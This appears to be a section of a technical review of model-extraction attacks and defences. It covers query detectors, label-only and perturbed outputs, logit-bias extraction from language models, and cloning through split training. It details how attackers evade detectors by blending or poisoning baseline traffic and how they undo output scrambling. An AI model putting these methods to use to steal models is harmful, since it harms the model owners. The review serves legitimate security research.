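Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, found a similar contrast between small language models trained on a stronger model's answers. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which could already do some school mathematics, gained 9.8 percentage points on a standard test from 100 questions and nothing more from 900. SmolLM2-360M started at 3.5% and gained 7.5 points after 1,000 questions, 10.4 after 3,000 and 15.9 after 10,000. Khilar argues that the first model already had the skill and learned only the answer format, while the second had to learn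 the skill. A participant in a merge is closer to the first case if its base model can already nearly do the victim's task.

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | Queries or training examples |
|---|---|---|
| ModelPirate, well informed | The victim's first nine layers and the base model's last three | About 100 |
| Khilar's first student | A model that already has the skill | 100, with no further gain at 900 |
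| Khilar's second student | A model that lacks the skill | 1,000 to 10,000, and still improving |
| The attack on SOLID | Most of the victim's layers, with random weights in the gap | 51,000 to 500,000, with little success |

A larger query budget doesn't always help an attacker. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested four attacks on a large language model with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. The simplest attack, which trains a smaller model directly on the answers, produced about equally capable copies at all three budgets. Two others produced less capable copies at the largest budget than at the smallest. Capping queries at 100 would have made little or no difference to how capable these attackers' copies were. However, the smaller model was already a competent assistant, and the main results don't include its score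 before the attack. It may have learned very little from the answers at any budget.

For partially merged models, the evidence covers only one query budget. The conference poster by Wu and colleagues shows how clone accuracy changes with the number of merged layers and with the attacker's share of the victim's data, but not with the number of queries, so an owner can't infer from it that a cap of 50 queries would be safe. The poster also doesn't show how many queries Knockoff, the older attack that works without the victim's layers, would need to match ModelPirate. Having those layers probably saves the attacker many queries, but the poster doesn't measure how many.

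### How detectors look for theft

Some detectors score each query on its own and flag the unusual ones, such as a photograph of a carpet sent to a model that classifies satellite images. Others compare the queries from one account with each other. PRADA, from 2019, measures the distance between each query and its nearest neighbour, and raises an alarm when these distances don't follow the bell curve assumed for normal use. SEAT looks for pairs of very similar queries, which an attacker may produce by making small changes to the same image.

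Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare a whole batch of incoming queries with past queries from normal users. Their software first turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that it can calculate how similar two queries are. It then computes a score called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar k(X,X) + \bar k(Y,Y) - 2\,\bar k(X,Y)$$

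Here $X$ is a batch of normal queries, $Y$ is the incoming batch, and $\bar k$ is the average similarity between pairs of queries. If the incoming queries are just like normal ones, all three averages might be 0.30, and the score is zero. If they resemble each other more (0.50) and normal queries less (0.25), the score is 0.30 + 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.30. Without needing any examples of attacks, the owner compares normal batches with each other to measure how much the score varies by chance, and sets the alarm just above that.

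Mixing attack queries with normal ones quickly weakens this signal. If a fraction $\rho$ of the batch comes from an attacker, the score is $\rho^2$ times its value for a pure attack. At 5%, that factor is 1/400, so the 0.30 in the example becomes 0.00075.

Khilar's detector looks for groups of accounts that act together. It summarises the topics of each account's queries, then searches for accounts whose topics differ from the average in the same direction. An attacker can make each account look more normal by adding ordinary questions, but this mainly shrinks the difference rather than changing its direction. The detector therefore ignores the size of the difference, a step Khilar calls hollowing.

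### Detection rates and false alarms

Liu, Guo and Dong tested their method on 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic, in batches of 1,500 queries. They adapted the older detectors to the same conditions. One detector in the table, Mahalanobis, measures how far queries lie from the centre of normal traffic. All values are percentages.

| Detector | False alarms on normal batches | Caught when 5% of the batch is stolen queries | Caught at 10% | Caught at 100% |
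|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 100.0 |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 77.8 |

In its original form, PRADA flagged 51.6% of normal users and 49.0% of attackers, which is no better than chance. SEAT flagged 14.3% of normal users and 15.0% of attackers. Both detectors were designed for images but tested on text, so these failures don't show how they would perform on the image models in the clone experiments.

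In testing, MMD raised about three false alarms per 1,000 normal batches, which is low enough to be practical. The rate could be higher in deployment, because the test's normal queries came from the same collections used to set the alarm threshold, while real users' interests change over time. When Khilar ran an MMD detector on later weeks of real chatbot traffic, aiming for a 1% false-alarm rate, the actual rate was 11.6%. The detector caught 60% of the campaigns that used questions from a mathematics dataset.

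Khilar's own detector did better in a final test on 17 weeks of traffic not used to design it. With false alarms at or below 1.9%, it caught every campaign that sent only dataset questions. When half of each account's queries were ordinary, it caught 50–96% of campaigns, depending on the setup. Detection was easier in these tests because the attacker's 50 accounts made up 14–50% of those under observation. When the attacker's share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low.

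The same detector also raises false alarms. It flagged ten harmless accounts every week when they worked through a mathematics test, as a customer comparing models might.

Attackers can also adapt to a detector they know about. In one test by Liu, Guo and Dong, an attacker chose queries closer to normal traffic, which reduced detection at the 5% share from 84% to 70%. However, this also lowered the copy's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%, and the detector still caught every batch at shares of 10% or more.

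Contaminating the traffic that the detector uses as its baseline for normal works better. When attackers' queries made up 5% of that baseline, MMD was comparing new batches with mixed traffic, so it raised false alarms on 62.7% of normal batches and caught only 0.3% of batches containing 5% attack queries. An attacker can produce this effect by starting slowly. In Khilar's test, gradually increasing the attack queries during the weeks used to calibrate the alarm cut the hollowed detector's success rate from 98% to 32%.

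A provider can also test a suspicious group of accounts by slowing them down at random times and checking whether other accounts take over the work. In Khilar's simulations, this caught every campaign that shifted its work to other accounts, but it also flagged legitimate teams with backup accounts 82–98% of the time. With weekly changes, the test took three months, while an attacker who needs 100 answers could finish on the first day.

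### When the attacker's queries are ordinary

All these detectors assume that an attacker's queries differ from normal ones, individually or as a group. Liu, Zhao and colleagues found that MMD and SEAT recognised an attack that generated its questions from templates and follow-ups, but neither could reliably tell normal traffic from an attack that drew natural-looking questions from a fixed collection.

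Khilar gives a mathematical limit on detection in the extreme case where genuine customers sometimes behave exactly like the attacker. If they do so in a fraction $\pi$ of weeks, and the owner accepts false alarms in a fraction $\alpha$ of weeks, a detector that uses only queries can catch the attacker at most $\alpha/\pi$ of the time. With $\alpha$ at 1% and such customers present in one week out of five, the limit is 5%. If they are present every week, the limit is 1%, and the detector catches the attacker no more often than it raises false alarms.

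A participant whose data is close to the victim's task can come near this extreme without trying. For example, if a hospital offers a service that reads chest scans, another hospital can submit scans from its own patients, just as ordinary customers do. Asokan notes that queries resembling the victim's own data can also make extraction more effective, so the attacker's best queries may also be the least suspicious.

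Attackers have a harder time on a general chatbot. In Khilar's experiments, the student model learned at most 42% as much from campaigns that escaped every detector as it did from a detectable campaign. One reason is that only 1.48% of real users' prompts were the kind of mathematics the attacker wanted, so the attacker had to ask for more mathematics than normal users do or waste most of its queries.

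Khilar's formula for this trade-off shows why a specialised service is different. Let $p$ be the share of normal queries that would be useful to an attacker, and $c$ the share of the attacker's own queries that are useful. Each query then gives the owner an average amount of evidence

$$d = c\ln\frac{c}{p} + (1-c)\ln\frac{1-c}{1-p}$$

and detection takes at least about $\ln(1/\alpha)/d$ queries on average, even if the owner knows which accounts to watch. The figures below use $\alpha = 1\%$, and the scan service is hypothetical.

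| Service | Useful share of normal queries | Useful share of the attacker's queries | Minimum queries before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | 1.48% | 50% | 3 |
| Chest-scan service | 90% | 95% | 276 |

The attacker on the scan service could finish a 100-query clone well before the owner had enough evidence. The minimum for the chatbot is very optimistic, since real detectors have to find the suspicious accounts first. A campaign like the one in the first row sent about 1,640 queries a week, yet Khilar's hollowed detector caught it in only 4% of weeks.

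Detection might still stop some versions of ModelPirate. A simple check for unusual inputs could plausibly catch attackers who query with images from their own task, such as textures sent to a model for satellite images. They would then have to query with satellite images, which are easy to get. Attackers who have some of the victim's training images are harder to spot, because those images look normal. The owner could check queries for exact copies of its training images, but attackers could probably evade this check by cropping the images slightly.

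Other designs that hide part of a model also depend on the attacker lacking suitable data. *PrivDNN* (2026) encrypts some of a network's weights. It considers a customer who resets those weights and tries to recover a model of similar accuracy, and it assumes that customers won't have many samples for this attack. That may be reasonable for customers, but participants in a merge have enough data to fine-tune a model, since otherwise they would have nothing to contribute.

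### What carries over to merged models

Wu and colleagues' poster does not report testing a query limit or a detector, so most of the evidence for these defences comes from ordinary prediction services, usually for text.

| Question | Measured on partially merged models | Measured on ordinary services |
|---|---|---|
| How many queries does a clone need? | About 100 were enough for many well-informed attackers | From 100 to many thousands, depending on what the attacker's model can already do |
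| Do detectors catch the attacker? | No results | Often, if the queries come from templates or datasets, but rarely if they look ordinary |
| How common are false alarms? | No results | From under 1% to over 50% |
| Do limits per account hold? | No results | Anthropic reports campaigns with thousands of accounts |

The small number of queries may be the biggest difference. If ModelPirate's 100 queries were spread evenly over ten batches of 1,500, they would make up 0.7% of the traffic, far below the lowest share that Liu, Guo and Dong tested. Smaller batches don't solve the problem, because with 100 queries per batch, MMD caught only 1.2% of attacks when 5% of the queries came from the attacker. It still caught nearly all batches in which at least half the queries did.

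Participants in a merge can also agree not to query one another's models because, unlike a public service and its users, they usually know each other. Such an agreement is hard to enforce if the models are sold to the public. But a hospital that runs its model only for its own staff can block all outside queries, so a rival would need help from someone inside.

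## Limiting output detail

A model owner who has to accept outside queries can still decide how much each answer contains. A service that classifies textures can return a single word, such as "striped", or the probability of every texture on its list. Many customers need only the word, but an attacker can use the probabilities to train a better copy of the model.

Returning only the predicted word, without probabilities, makes clones less accurate, though sometimes by just a few percentage points. Some model owners falsify the probabilities instead, but attackers can often correct the false values or ignore them.

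### From activations to labels

The raw scores from a classifier's last layer are called *logits*. The final step turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Precise probabilities reveal almost as much as the raw scores $z$, because $\log p_a - \log p_b = z_a - z_b$. An attacker can therefore recover the raw scores except for a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect the probabilities.

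The table lists the outputs an owner could return for one image, from most to least detailed. The model is a ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on DTD's 47 textures.

| Output | Size of one answer | What a cloner can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | 38,400 numbers per layer | Train a replacement for each layer separately |
| Raw scores | 47 numbers | Match the strength of every possible answer |
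| Full probabilities | 46 free numbers | Almost the same |
| The three likeliest textures, with probabilities | 3 names and 3 numbers | Learn which textures come closest to the chosen one |
| Probabilities rounded to one decimal place | About 35 bits at most, if they still add up to 1 | See large differences but not small ones |
| Label alone | About 5.6 bits at most | Learn which texture has the highest score |

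Customers rarely need internal activations, but joint training can expose them, along with gradients (the corrections used to update the weights).

The probabilities of the lower-ranked classes help an attacker clone the victim's model because they show how it relates the classes to each other. If a photograph of dry mud gets 0.7 for "cracked" and 0.2 for "veined", the clone learns that the image looks somewhat veined and hardly polka-dotted. The label alone would show only that the image is "cracked".

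### How much 100 answers contain

ModelPirate uses about 100 queries. With full probabilities, 100 answers from the texture classifier contain 100 × 46 = 4,600 free real numbers, since the 47th probability in each answer follows from the others. With labels alone, they contain at most

$$100 \times \log_2 47 \approx 556 \text{ bits}$$

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the service sends each probability as a 32-bit number, the 4,600 numbers take up 147,200 bits, about 265 times as many as the labels. Rounding to one decimal place reduces this to about 3,500 bits.

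These figures are upper limits on what an attacker can learn from the answers, but the accuracy of its clone also depends on what the attacker already knows. An attacker that has narrowed the possibilities to 1,000 candidate clones could, in principle, pick out the best one with ten bits of information from the answers. A participant that starts from the base model's layers is closer to this position than to starting from nothing.

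The limit also counts information that the attacker doesn't need. The untuned ViT-B/32 model already recognises 44% of the DTD images, so many of the victim's labels only confirm what the attacker could have guessed. Similarly, probabilities add very little to the labels if the victim's model is 99.9% certain of every answer.

### Clones trained on labels alone

In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) measured how much less accurate an attacker's clone is when a service returns less detail. Their attacker knew the architecture of the victim's model and collected its answers for 50,000 ordinary photographs. The table gives the accuracy of the best clone from any of the attacks they tried.

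| Victim's task | Victim's accuracy | Clone, full probabilities | Clone, one decimal place | Clone, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 (objects) | 85.7% | 83.0% | 81.8% | 75.8% |
| CUB200 (bird species) | 82.2% | 71.3% | 66.3% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 75.1% | 66.0% | 64.8% | 61.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 93.7% | 87.9% | 87.4% | 86.2% |

Rounding the probabilities barely helped except on the bird dataset, CUB200, where the attacker lost five points. When only labels were returned, the attacker lost 18 points on CUB200, seven on Caltech256 and less than two on CIFAR-10. The loss was probably largest on CUB200 because many bird species look alike, so the attacker can learn a lot from the probabilities about which features separate them. The amount of information in a label doesn't explain the difference, since Caltech256 labels contain slightly more than CUB200 labels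 (8.0 bits against 7.6).

The best label-only attack in all four cases recovered some of the missing detail by querying the model with slightly altered versions of the same image. If the model labels seven of ten versions "sparrow" and three "finch", the attacker can use 0.7 and 0.3 as rough probabilities. This takes several queries per image, so limiting output detail works better when queries are also limited. An attacker with 100 queries who used ten per image could cover only ten images.

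Labels were much less useful to attackers that generated their own images from a small starting set. On Caltech256, the best clone of this kind fell from 63% to 32% with only labels. But *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 attack that used generated images and only labels to reach about 93% of the victim's performance on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

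### Would labels stop ModelPirate?

ModelPirate trains the clone to match the victim's numerical outputs. The poster by Wu and colleagues doesn't specify whether these are raw scores or probabilities. It also reports no test in which the victim returns only labels, so the effect of label-only answers on cloning a partially merged model is unmeasured.

The attack could still run on labels. For each image, the attacker would set the victim's answer to 1 and every other answer to 0, then train the clone to match those values.

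The closest evidence comes from *No Privacy Left Outside*, the 2023 study of secure hardware, in which returning only labels did little to protect a model once attackers had most of its layers. For the network trained on CIFAR-100, the attacker's query limit works out to fewer than 500 images. With the last layer hidden, the stolen model still came within 12 percentage points of an unprotected one.

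Limiting output detail may affect ModelPirate's most successful attackers more, because they had none of the victim's data and queried with images from their own task. When a satellite-image model labels a photograph of a carpet "forest", the label is nearly meaningless, but the full probabilities still show how the model responds to the carpet's colours and patterns. But if the attackers' clones were already accurate before any training, limiting the detail would make almost no difference.

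### Keeping the label and changing the probabilities

Some customers need the model's probabilities as well as its label. A hospital might want a doctor to review every scan on which the model is less than 90% certain, and other users rely on probabilities to notice inputs unlike anything in the training data. Some defences therefore return probabilities but change them to mislead anyone trying to clone the model.

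Tang and colleagues set two conditions for the changed probabilities $\hat y$, where $y$ is the true list:

$$\arg\max_c \hat y_c = \arg\max_c y_c, \qquad \sum_c |\hat y_c - y_c| \le \varepsilon$$

The first keeps the most likely answer on top, so customers who read only the label see no difference. The second limits the total change to $\varepsilon$, which was 1.0 in the main experiments, where the largest possible change is 2.

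A limit of 1.0 still allows very misleading answers. If a model gives "ill" 0.95 and "healthy" 0.05, the owner can return 0.51 and 0.49, a total change of 0.88. The doctor would then review a scan that the model had classified with high confidence. Returning only the label, equivalent to 1 and 0, would change the probabilities by a total of only 0.10. For a classifier with two possible answers, label-only output never exceeds the limit.

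### Scrambling answers with a fixed table

In 2024, Wu, Fu and colleagues, in *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix*, proposed a defence called EMMA. (This is a different team from the one behind ModelPirate.) The owner multiplies each list of probabilities by a fixed table, and each row of the table determines how much of one class's probability moves to the others. A small example:

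$$(0.7,\ 0.2,\ 0.1)\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.4&0.1\\0.1&0.5&0.4\\0.4&0.1&0.5\end{pmatrix}=(0.41,\ 0.39,\ 0.20)$$

The first answer still ranks highest, but narrowly. If the model had been less certain, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the result would have been 0.33, 0.41 and 0.26, and the customer would have received the wrong label. EMMA therefore reduces accuracy somewhat for honest users, and the owner decides how large a reduction to accept.

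To choose the numbers in the table, the owner trains a stand-in for the attacker's clone. The stand-in takes a training step on the scrambled answers, then the owner adjusts the table to make the stand-in perform worse while keeping the victim's labels correct as far as possible. These two steps repeat until the table stops changing much. This works better than spreading the probabilities evenly. In one test on CIFAR-10, the clone reached 32% accuracy with the optimised table and 71% with an even one, although the victim's accuracy was also about a point lower with the optimised table.

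The next table shows clone accuracy with and without EMMA, at two levels of accuracy loss for the victim. "Matched" attackers query with images similar to the victim's training data.

| Victim's task | Attacker's images | No defence | Victim loses 1 point | Victim loses 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unrelated | 85.2% | 61.8% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Matched | 91.8% | 84.1% | 77.5% |
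| CIFAR-100 | Unrelated | 52.0% | 28.0% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Matched | 66.8% | 56.7% | 31.5% |
| CUB200 | Unrelated | 48.9% | 19.1% | 13.1% |
| CUB200 | Matched | 62.1% | 36.4% | 26.3% |

EMMA is much weaker against matched queries. On CIFAR-10, when it lowered the defended model's accuracy by one point, it lowered the stolen copy's accuracy by 23 points if the attacker used unrelated images, but by only eight if the attacker used matched images. A hospital that merges models with other hospitals should expect attackers to have matched images.

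The owner could also answer queries with an ensemble of models of different designs, trained to imitate the original model on ordinary inputs and to be hard for a simulated attacker to copy. But running several models for every query takes a lot of compute, and an attacker can still train on the ensemble's labels if they are usually right.

Owners who train a defence against a stand-in attacker also have to guess how the real one will behave. A defence optimised for one of the attacker's possible training methods may do little against another. *Model Privacy* (2025), a theoretical treatment of model stealing, analyses known and unknown attack strategies separately and estimates worst-case protection against the unknown ones.

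### How attackers undo the changes

The attackers in EMMA's main experiments trained directly on the scrambled answers, but a more careful attacker could probably work out the table. If the victim model's unscrambled probabilities for an image are close to (1, 0, 0), the scrambled answer is close to the table's first row, (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). One clear image of each class would reveal the whole table, so 47 clear photographs might be enough for the texture classifier.

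The attacker could then apply the same table to its clone's outputs during training and compare the results with the scrambled answers. To match them, the clone would have to learn the unscrambled probabilities. Researchers who train models on wrongly labelled data already use tables this way to correct for the errors, and Wu and Fu's team got the idea from that work.

Tang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could recover the true probabilities under other defences. Their attacker knows how the owner changes the probabilities, so it can apply the same change to many possible true answers. It keeps those whose results are close to the answer it received and averages them. For example, if true values of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 all become 0.60, an attacker that receives 0.60 guesses 0.92.

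The table compares an attack that takes the answers at face value with the most effective of all the attacks. Reverse sigmoid and MAD are earlier defences, and MAD changes the answers to steer the clone's training in the wrong direction. Tang and colleagues developed ModelGuard-W and ModelGuard-S.

| What the owner returns | Caltech256, face value | Caltech256, best attack | CUB200, face value | CUB200, best attack |
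|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 83.0% | 83.0% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 76.9% | 82.8% | 57.7% | 71.4% |
| MAD | 66.2% | 82.8% | 49.9% | 71.2% |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.0% | 80.8% | 32.1% | 67.7% |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.7% | 75.2% | 53.0% | 55.6% |
| Labels only | 72.5% | 75.8% | 49.1% | 53.3% |

ModelGuard-W looks like the strongest defence if the attacker uses its outputs as given. If the attacker doesn't, it looks like one of the weakest, and MAD lost its entire effect in that case.

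To save computing time, however, the recovery attack searched only near the true probabilities, which a real attacker wouldn't know. An older attack, D-DAE, didn't need those probabilities because it used examples from the attacker's own models to train a network to undo the defence's changes. Against MAD, D-DAE raised clone accuracy to 80.2% on Caltech256, almost as high as with no defence, and to 60.9% on CUB200, recovering about half of the accuracy lost to MAD. Against ModelGuard-W, it did worse than using the altered answers as they were.

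Even an attacker that can't undo the changes can ignore the probabilities and train only on the labels, which these defences leave correct. Against reverse sigmoid, MAD and both versions of ModelGuard, this produced clones with 72.5% accuracy on Caltech256 and 49.1% on CUB200, the same as when the owner returns only labels. A defence that never changes the label therefore can't protect better than label-only output against an attacker that ignores the probabilities.

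Adding fresh random noise to every answer doesn't solve the problem either, because an attacker with enough queries can submit the same image repeatedly and average the noise away.

### Giving many inputs the same answer

Tang and colleagues designed ModelGuard-S to resist attackers that undo a defense's changes to the model's outputs. The model's owner keeps a list of past answers for each label. For each new query, the owner returns the first answer on the list within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. If there is none, the owner returns the true answer and adds it to the list. Many different inputs therefore get identical probabilities, so an attacker can't tell them apart.

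The owner uses the first close answer on the list rather than the closest because the list grows. Otherwise, the same image could get a different answer after a new entry was added, and the attacker would learn from the change that the true answer lies near the boundary between the two answers.

Tang and colleagues support the design with a bound on how well anyone could recover the true probabilities:

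$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde Y - Y\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{NK}{2\pi e}\exp\left(\frac{2}{NK}\,h(Y \mid \hat Y)\right)$$

$Y$ is the set of true answers to $N$ queries with $K$ classes each, $\hat Y$ is what the owner returned, and $\tilde Y$ is the attacker's reconstruction. $h(Y \mid \hat Y)$ measures how uncertain the true answers remain once the attacker has seen the returned ones. The greater this uncertainty, the larger the attacker's error must be, whatever the reconstruction method.

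As written, the bound is zero, because the probabilities in each answer add up to 1, which makes $h$ minus infinity. Leaving one probability out of each answer would fix this. Even then, the bound would apply to recovering probabilities, not to the clone's accuracy, and a clone can be accurate without recovering them precisely.

The measured protection is about the same as with labels alone, slightly better on three of the four datasets and slightly worse on the bird dataset. The advantage is that customers still receive probabilities, although these can be quite wrong. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and only two answers, any two answers with the same label are close enough to count as a match. If the first "ill" scan has a probability of 0.97, every later "ill" scan will also come back as 0.97, even one that the model rated 0.52. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would make the returned probabilities more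 accurate but would also protect less.

ModelGuard-S also has a weakness against short attacks, because the first answer it gives for each label is always the true one. If a cloner were the first user of a new texture service and its 100 images received 40 different labels, at least 40 of the answers it got would be exact. The owner could prevent this by filling the list beforehand with answers to its own images.

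A hospital that wants to give some indication of the model's certainty could instead return each label marked "confident" or "uncertain". This reveals at most one extra bit per query and doesn't mislead doctors, but it would need testing against clone attacks.

### Returning wrong labels to suspected attackers

To do better than label-only output, the owner has to return some wrong labels, preferably only to attackers. One earlier defence, Adaptive Misinformation, gives false answers for images that look unlike the training data. In Tang and colleagues' tests on the birds, it reduced the accuracy of a clone trained on labels from 49.1% to 27.3% and lowered the victim's accuracy by one point. It was much less effective against an attacker that used the probabilities, whose clone reached 52.1% without trying to recover the original probabilities.

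Mei and colleagues compare an account's recent queries as a group, instead of single images, with the victim's training data and return random labels if the two differ too much. They assume that honest customers' queries resemble the training data more than an attacker's do. They argue that anyone with enough data from the same source wouldn't need to steal the model.

That argument doesn't hold for every participant in a merge. A hospital may have thousands of suitable scans but no diagnoses for them, and the victim's labels would supply the diagnoses. Its queries would also look like an honest customer's, so the owner would have no reason to give it false labels.

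### Scores and text from language models

A language model's last layer gives a raw score to every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more. It calculates these scores from a much shorter internal list of perhaps 4,000 numbers, so they can't vary independently. A toy model with two internal numbers, $a$ and $b$, might give three tokens the scores $a$, $b$ and $a + b$. Anyone who saw enough score lists would notice that the third score is always the sum of the other two, which is an exact fact about the last layer.

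*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) showed that researchers could steal one layer of a commercial model. It describes this as the first time anyone had extracted precise information from a deployed transformer. It found no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and left open whether such attacks are a greater threat than distillation.

The attack can still work when a service returns only text, because some services let customers raise or lower the score of a chosen token, a setting called logit bias. An attacker can work out the gap between two tokens' scores by finding how large an adjustment makes one beat the other. A provider therefore has to remove or restrict this setting as well as withhold the scores. OpenAI and Google both restricted their interfaces after the researchers reported the attack.

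The texture classifier doesn't leak its last layer in this way because it has only 47 scores but several hundred internal numbers, so its scores can vary independently. A participant that merges language models and keeps the last layers private has this problem and should be more careful about returning raw scores.

Text alone still gives a cloner a lot of information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, so a 500-token answer can carry up to about 8,300 bits, fifteen times as many as all 100 texture labels. The real amount is much lower because most words are predictable, but a written answer can also show the steps that led to it. One of Khilar's student models improved at mathematics by training on such answers, and Anthropic has accused laboratories of using the same approach on a far larger scale to distill Claude.

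Restricting access to scores and logit bias mainly protects the exact weights of the last layer. To stop a rival from training on the model's output text, the owner would also have to withhold that text, which customers pay for.

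## Joint fine-tuning when the owner withholds layers

A hospital may want to fine-tune a vendor's model on its own scans without sending them out, while the vendor wants to keep most of the model private. Two arrangements are meant to meet both needs. In split training, the hospital runs the first layers and the vendor's server runs the rest. In offsite-tuning, the hospital gets a few of the model's original layers and an emulator, which is a compressed stand-in for the others.

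In both split training and offsite-tuning, the client has to receive something that depends on the withheld layers, or it couldn't train its own layers. In split training, clients can use what they receive to build clones almost as accurate as the original. Offsite-tuning may be safer, but the usual test only measures how well the emulator performs, not whether a client could rebuild the withheld layers from it.

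### One round of split training

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, studied a version with several clients and one server. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who wrote about unauthorised merging.) At the start of each pass through the data, the server averages the clients' copies of the first layers and sends the average back. Training then repeats these steps:

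1. The client runs a batch of images through its layers and sends the resulting activations $A$ to the server, along with the correct labels.
2. The server runs the remaining layers and calculates the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which measures how wrong the predictions are.
3. The server works backwards through its layers, updates their weights, and sends the client the gradient $\nabla_A \mathcal{L}$. This tells the client how the loss would change if each number in $A$ changed slightly.
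4. The client continues backwards from that gradient and updates its own layers.

The server never sends its weights, and it can keep its predictions secret. But it has to return gradients, because the client can't train its layers without them.

### Working out the predictions from the gradients

A client can sometimes calculate the prediction from the gradient, because the gradient depends on the prediction. Suppose the server holds only the last layer of a model with two possible answers. The layer's weights are (2, 1) for "healthy" and (1, 3) for "ill", and the model gives a scan an 80% chance of showing illness. With the standard loss, the gradient is the average of the two sets of weights, weighted by their probabilities, minus the weights for the label the client sent.

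| Label the client sends | Gradient it receives |
|---|---|
| Healthy | (−0.8, 1.6) |
| Ill | (0.2, −0.4) |

The first gradient is four times as large as the second, so the model must assign "ill" four times the probability of "healthy". From this ratio, the client recovers the 80% probability that the server withheld. Subtracting the second gradient from the first gives (−1, 2), which is the difference between the two sets of weights.

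The weights are only this easy to recover when the server holds a single layer. Li and colleagues note that with two layers, gradients alone leave some signs unknown. The predictions are a different matter. If $g_c$ is the gradient for label $c$ and $p_c$ is the model's probability for that label, then

$$\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c\, g_c = 0$$

however many layers the server holds. A client that submits the same image with every possible label can usually solve this for the probabilities, as long as the server's weights stay the same between requests and it adds no noise.

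This matters because Li and colleagues recommend blocking predictions. When they allowed predictions, older attacks built very accurate clones even with many layers on the server. None of their own five attacks uses the equation above, although one compares gradient directions to roughly estimate the probabilities. With ten possible labels, 100,000 gradients would give a client the full probabilities for 10,000 images. The results below may therefore understate what a client could do.

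### Clones from the client's own layers

The 2023 experiments used VGG-11, an image classifier with 11 layers, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The victim's model was 91.89% accurate. The simplest successful attack was essentially "model completion" again and used no gradients. The client attached new layers to the ones it had received and trained on 1,000 labelled images from the victim's training data.

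| Layers on the server | Clone trained on 1,000 images | Best clone without training images | Same 1,000 images, without the client-side layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.05% | 92.02% | 49.64% |
| 5 | 90.82% | 84.93% | 49.64% |
| 8 | 70.28% | 35.48% | 49.64% |

With five layers on the server, the clone was about one percentage point less accurate than the victim's model and gave the same answer on 95% of test images. The last column shows that little of this came from the 1,000 images. Even with three of the eleven layers, the client gained about 20 points over training alone.

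Limiting predictions or gradients can't stop this attack, since the client needs only the layers it already holds and some labelled data. Hiding the structure of the server's layers wouldn't help much either. When the attacker guessed the structure wrong, using an extra layer or layers half as wide, the clone lost less than one point.

Withholding layers protected the model better on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the clone was more than 20 points less accurate than the victim's model when the server kept five layers. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, withholding only two layers of a different network left its clone about 10 points behind.

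### Attacks without training data

A client with no suitable images can use the server's gradients to make some. In the crafting attack, the client starts with random noise, labels it "cat", and requests the gradient. It changes the image to reduce the loss and repeats this until the server's model classifies the image as a cat. The resulting images rarely look like real objects, but they have labels, and the client can train a clone on them. In a second attack, the client trains a generator to produce such images in bulk.

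The third attack, gradient matching, uses real images from another dataset. It trains the clone's new layers so that they produce the same gradients as the victim's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \left\| \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{clone}} - \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{victim}} \right\|^2$$

where $x$ is the input image. The table compares clone accuracy with five layers on the server.

| Attack | Fine-tuning, 100,000 gradients | Fine-tuning, 10,000 gradients | Training from scratch |
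|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting images | 83.5% | 76.7% | 35.6% |
| Training a generator | 84.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% |
| Matching gradients | 80.3% | 65.8% | 12.1% |

Cutting the budget by 90% weakened the first two attacks by only four to seven points. A client training normally requests a gradient for every image in every pass, so a server could hardly set a much lower limit without interfering with training.

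Training from scratch protects the server better than fine-tuning does because the server's weights keep changing. The model may classify an image as a cat early in training and as a truck later. Gradient matching is affected most, with accuracy close to the 10% expected from guessing. In fine-tuning, the server's weights stay fixed or change very slowly, so gradients collected on different days still come from nearly the same model.

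An owner might also notice these attacks, because the attackers' noise and false labels lowered the victim's accuracy by two to three points during training from scratch. The attack that uses real training images avoids this drop. With 5,000 images per client, it still reached 89.9% when the model was trained from scratch, compared with 72.6% without the client-side layers.

### Protecting the model exposes the data

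The owner can withhold more of the model by moving more layers to the server, but the client then runs fewer layers before sending its activations, so they stay closer to the original images. The server can train a second network, using similar images of its own, to reconstruct the client's images from those activations.

Li and colleagues measured privacy by the error in the reconstructed images. Moving from four server layers to five reduced the clone's accuracy from 91.0% to 90.2%, but nearly halved the reconstruction error, from 0.0217 to 0.0114. For a hospital, that would be a large loss of privacy with almost no added protection for the vendor's model. To really hinder cloning, the vendor would have to withhold layers nearer the input, which the hospital most needs to keep.

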